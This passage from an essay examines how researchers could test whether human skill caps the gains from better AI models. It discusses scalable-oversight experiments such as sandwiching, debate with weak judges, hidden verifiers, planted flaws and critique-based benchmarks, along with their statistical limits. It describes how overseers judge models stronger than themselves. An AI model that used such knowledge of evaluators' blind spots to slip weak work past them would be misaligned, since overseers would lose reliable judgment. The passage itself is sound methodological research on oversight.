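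Statisticians call the last column the *interaction*, because it measures how much the effect of a better model depends on the person's skill:

interaction = (expert with newer model − expert with older model) − (novice with newer model − novice with older model)

The interaction alone cannot distinguish the hypotheses. Dependence without a ceiling and a capability ceiling both produce an interaction of zero, and only the size of the gains separates them. A positive interaction does not establish a supervision ceiling either. If novices rose from 50 to 55 while experts rose from 60 to 75, the interaction would be +10, although the novices were still improving.

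Whether novices or experts gain more from a better model also depends on the scale. Suppose the better model raises novices' scores from 50 to 60 out of 100 and experts' scores from 80 to 88. Novices gain two more points than experts, but experts close 40% of the gap to a perfect score, while novices close only 20%. The choice of scale matters much less if novices' scores stay flat while experts' scores rise.

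Showing that scores stay flat from one model to the next requires many participants. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and 30 novices use each model. Even if the two averages were identical, the 95% confidence interval for the novices' gain would run from about −8 to +8 points. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 430 novices per model.

Even with perfect measurement, a flat line between two models cannot show whether progress has stopped or only paused. In the earlier example of a judge who gave all good work the same top mark, gains shrank and later grew again. A rise from 50 to 60 also does not rule out a ceiling at 62. To show a ceiling, researchers would need to test several models across a wide range of capability and see the novices' line flatten while the experts' line kept rising.

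*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) came closer to this than most. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, each with one of 13 models. Expert graders scored the work on a seven-point scale, and Merali's post about the experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, reports the results. On tasks that did not require tools, the graders also scored each model's own answer to the same prompt. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models scored above 6. People without AI averaged 3.5, while people with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had.

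That looks very much like a supervision ceiling that arises when people use a model. But participants could have avoided it by submitting a strong model's first answer, and had good reason to, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. Either their prompts worked less well than the plain task description, or they made good drafts worse. This experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, but one that had different people formulate the task and evaluate the answers could. A flat average might also hide skilled participants who exceeded the ceiling.

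Merali's 2024 preregistration, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, already listed the interaction between a participant's ability and the model's training computation as a main outcome. In an experiment with 300 translators (Merali, 2024), better models saved less skilled translators four times as much time as skilled ones, which fits substitution, at least for speed.

Merali is building a standing panel of professionals who will repeat standard tasks whenever a major model appears, which would supply the missing data points. But the panelists will presumably get better at using models over time, so the study would need new recruits for each round to keep the quality of supervision constant.

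### Who keeps score

Merali's graders were experts in the kind of work they scored. A panel that scores research proposals may share the evaluators' blind spots, in which case it would miss a real improvement and the results would look like a ceiling. Researchers can avoid this by hiding a verifier, waiting for outcomes or finding much stronger judges, though each solution is incomplete.

**Hiding a verifier.** Researchers can choose a task that has a reliable verifier, hide it from the participants and use it only for scoring. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did this with models in every role. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Hidden tests and answer keys then showed whether the judge was right. In three of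 five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human non-experts decided which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and decided again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when judges heard from only one advocate. Debate evidently corrected some misconceptions, but it is less clear that the judges ended up better than chance. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time.

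Both results matter for the design because this kind of help changes how well people evaluate. An experimenter testing for a supervision ceiling has to give every evaluator the same help with every model.

An experiment with a hidden verifier cannot cover the open-ended part of a task, because someone has already formulated the problem and decided what counts as success. Developers may also have trained the newer model on similar checkable problems, in which case it will improve more in the experiment than on tasks that nobody can check. Elasky and colleagues treat it as an untested hypothesis that results from code and logic extend to less checkable work.

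Participants could use a model to forecast events, predict which published findings will replicate, or choose proposals for other people to carry out, and researchers could then wait for the outcomes. Whether a finding replicates does not depend on anyone's taste, but luck affects outcomes. If 20% of ordinary proposals and 30% of well-chosen ones led to a useful result, a study would need about 290 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to carry out some rejected proposals to show what the evaluators had missed.

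The newer model would be obsolete by the time the results arrived. Forecasts can resolve within weeks, but newer models are trained on data about more recent events, so researchers would have to give every model the same documents to separate better judgment from newer information. Some ideas take decades to show their value, as entropy did in dynamical systems, and no practical study could wait that long.

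In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called **sandwiching**. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help. At the end, the experts judge how well the participants did.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified first experiment. They used answer keys instead of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it.

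| | Specialised exam questions | Reading questions with a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Each column includes data from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group because that person did better alone than the model did.

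People may have made these gains without being able to judge the model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to get the exam questions right. They suggest that people may have given their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't.

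A rough calculation supports them. With four options per question, someone who scores 57.2% knows about 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. The model was also right 57.2% of the time when simply asked. If it was equally accurate on the questions that people could not answer, people who copied its answers to those questions would score 75.6%, almost exactly the observed score. The same calculation gives 72% for the reading questions, a few points below the actual result. This kind of advantage disappears once the model knows everything its users know.

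Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to a more open-ended task, writing the requirements for a website. A model played the users, who had detailed wishes but began with one vague request. In one condition, they chatted freely with the system. In another, the system broke the project into small decisions and had them choose or rank options. With GPT-5, the final document met 67% of their wishes when they made these small decisions and 50% when they chatted freely. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it met 55% and 36%.

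The way a system asks questions can improve the results for people who are weak at formulating requests. But each simulated user started with a complete set of wishes, so the experiment measured how well the system drew them out and did not test whether they were worth having. A model also did most of the scoring.

Leike points out that sandwiching works only where researchers have experts they can trust. In TASTE, experienced researchers comparing ordinary pairs of proposals agreed about as often as they would by chance, so there may be no such experts for research proposals.

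Leike prefers to test evaluators by planting flaws. A person or a model adds a subtle flaw to an answer, and researchers randomly show each evaluator either the original or the altered version. Researchers don't need to know how good the original is, because the altered version is worse by design. A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators might detect the editing instead of the flaw. The test also doesn't measure whether evaluators can recognize an outstanding proposal, which someone who catches every planted flaw may still overlook.

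### Measuring near the limit of human understanding

As models improve, fewer judges are more capable than the models they assess. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer write hard enough questions, confirm the answers or assess whole solutions. It proposes that people judge only specific alleged errors. A mathematician may be unable to check a 50-page proof but can often tell whether one step follows from the previous one.

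The experiment used eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote and answered one question per area, which produced 352 questions. The other models looked for faults, and a question was dropped if it was badly posed or if the model that wrote it had answered it wrongly. The other models then answered the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question criticized their answers. If the judge models disagreed about an alleged error, qualified people decided, which took them about 90 hours in total. An answer counted as correct if no critic could show an error in it.

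The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics competitions, and it barely changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges. This is encouraging for anyone who needs weak judges to rank strong models. However, the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly. The four strongest models clustered at the top. A search for a plateau depends on telling such models apart, and the experiment provides less evidence about whether this method can do that.

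Marro and colleagues also limit the method to fields where a short, checkable piece of evidence, such as a counterexample, can show that an answer is wrong. Like critiques, the method cannot be used to determine whether a research question is worth asking.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, are less hopeful about doing without scarce experts. In their model, a test item's power to distinguish between leading models is

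φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models, and z is how predictable the item has become through leaks or through developers' preparation for the test. The function φ peaks when difficulty matches capability. As c rises, easy items stop separating the models, and developers of tests need harder ones, which few people can write.

As evidence, Esposito and Zhang analyse pay for over 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts to train and evaluate AI. On average, they earned 15–25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

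The pay gap suggests that this kind of judgment is scarce, but it does not show that only people can write the hardest items. The model includes that assumption because it makes difficulty depend only on human input. In Marro and colleagues' experiment, however, AI models wrote every question. Rare experts may therefore become unnecessary for writing hard mathematics questions but still be needed to judge open-ended work.

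### Varying the trainers

The crop disease experiment uses finished models, so it cannot test the training version of the hypothesis. To test that version, researchers would give identical copies of one model to separate groups of novice and expert trainers. Each group would provide the same number of judgments, and the training settings would stay the same. A hidden verifier or a blind panel would then score the trained copies. Repeating this with more capable starting models would show whether the novice-trained copies level off while the expert-trained copies keep improving. The weak-to-strong experiments had a similar structure, but used small models in place of human trainers.

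To isolate evaluation, experts and novices must judge the same outputs, because differences in quality between outputs can also affect how accurately people label them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) presents a model in which label accuracy depends on β²σ², where β is the annotator's ability and σ² is the variance in output quality. Accuracy is about 72.5% when this product is 2 and 77.8% when it is 4. Novices who compared more varied outputs could therefore label as accurately as experts who compared similar ones. To isolate formulation, each group would set its own training tasks and the same raters would judge all the results.

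An appendix to *QUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, reports a small version of this test with models as judges. The experiment changed only the model that applied the rubrics and kept the tasks, rubrics, starting model and settings the same. On a set of hard prompts, the starting model scored 68.6. After training, it scored 71.2 with a large Qwen judge, 71.9 with a much smaller one and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also graded these final tests, so it evidently did not favour the model it had helped to train.

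The choice of judge made little difference, perhaps because the rubrics left little for the judge to decide. A test of trainers' skill should therefore vary who writes the rubrics as well as who applies them.

The experiment also needs to compare novices with the very best trainers, because a comparison with average professionals might find no difference and miss what the best could add. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, and only the best annotations can improve them further. The number of trainers matters as much as the number of labels, since 10,000 judgments from five experts still reflect the views of five people.

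### What would count against each version

| Strength | Against the training version | Against the use version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Copies trained by novices do as well as copies trained by experts. | Novices and experts get equally good results from the same model. |
| Slower progress | Better starting models bring equal gains whether or not the trainers have a verifier. | Better models improve people's results equally whether or not they have a verifier. |
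| Fixed level | Copies trained by novices keep improving past the best work that novices can set and reward. | Novices' results keep improving past the best work that novices can ask for and recognise. |

Researchers could test whether progress is slower without a verifier by using a task that has one. They would show its verdicts to half of the participants and hide them from the rest, but score everyone with it so that the two groups' progress could be compared. On TasteVal's four tasks with a hidden score, the newer of two Claude models was about nine times as efficient as the older one, compared with eight times when both could see the score. This hints that hiding the verdicts may not slow progress, though no human users took part.

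To test the fixed-level claim, researchers need to measure the level before the experiment. They could ask novices to rank proposals of known quality and note where their rankings stop being better than chance. If the novices' later results with AI passed that point and kept rising, the claim would be false for that task and those people. Without this measurement, a defender of the claim can always reply that the novices have not reached the level yet. A defender can also decide afterwards that the task must have had a reliable verifier, since people improved at it.

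Protected in this way, the hypothesis is reduced to the claim that people cannot knowingly choose an improvement they cannot detect. That is true, but it does not predict how good the results will be, because people can get better work from a better model without noticing the difference. If no expert and no later outcome could ever reveal the improvement, no observation could show whether the ceiling exists.
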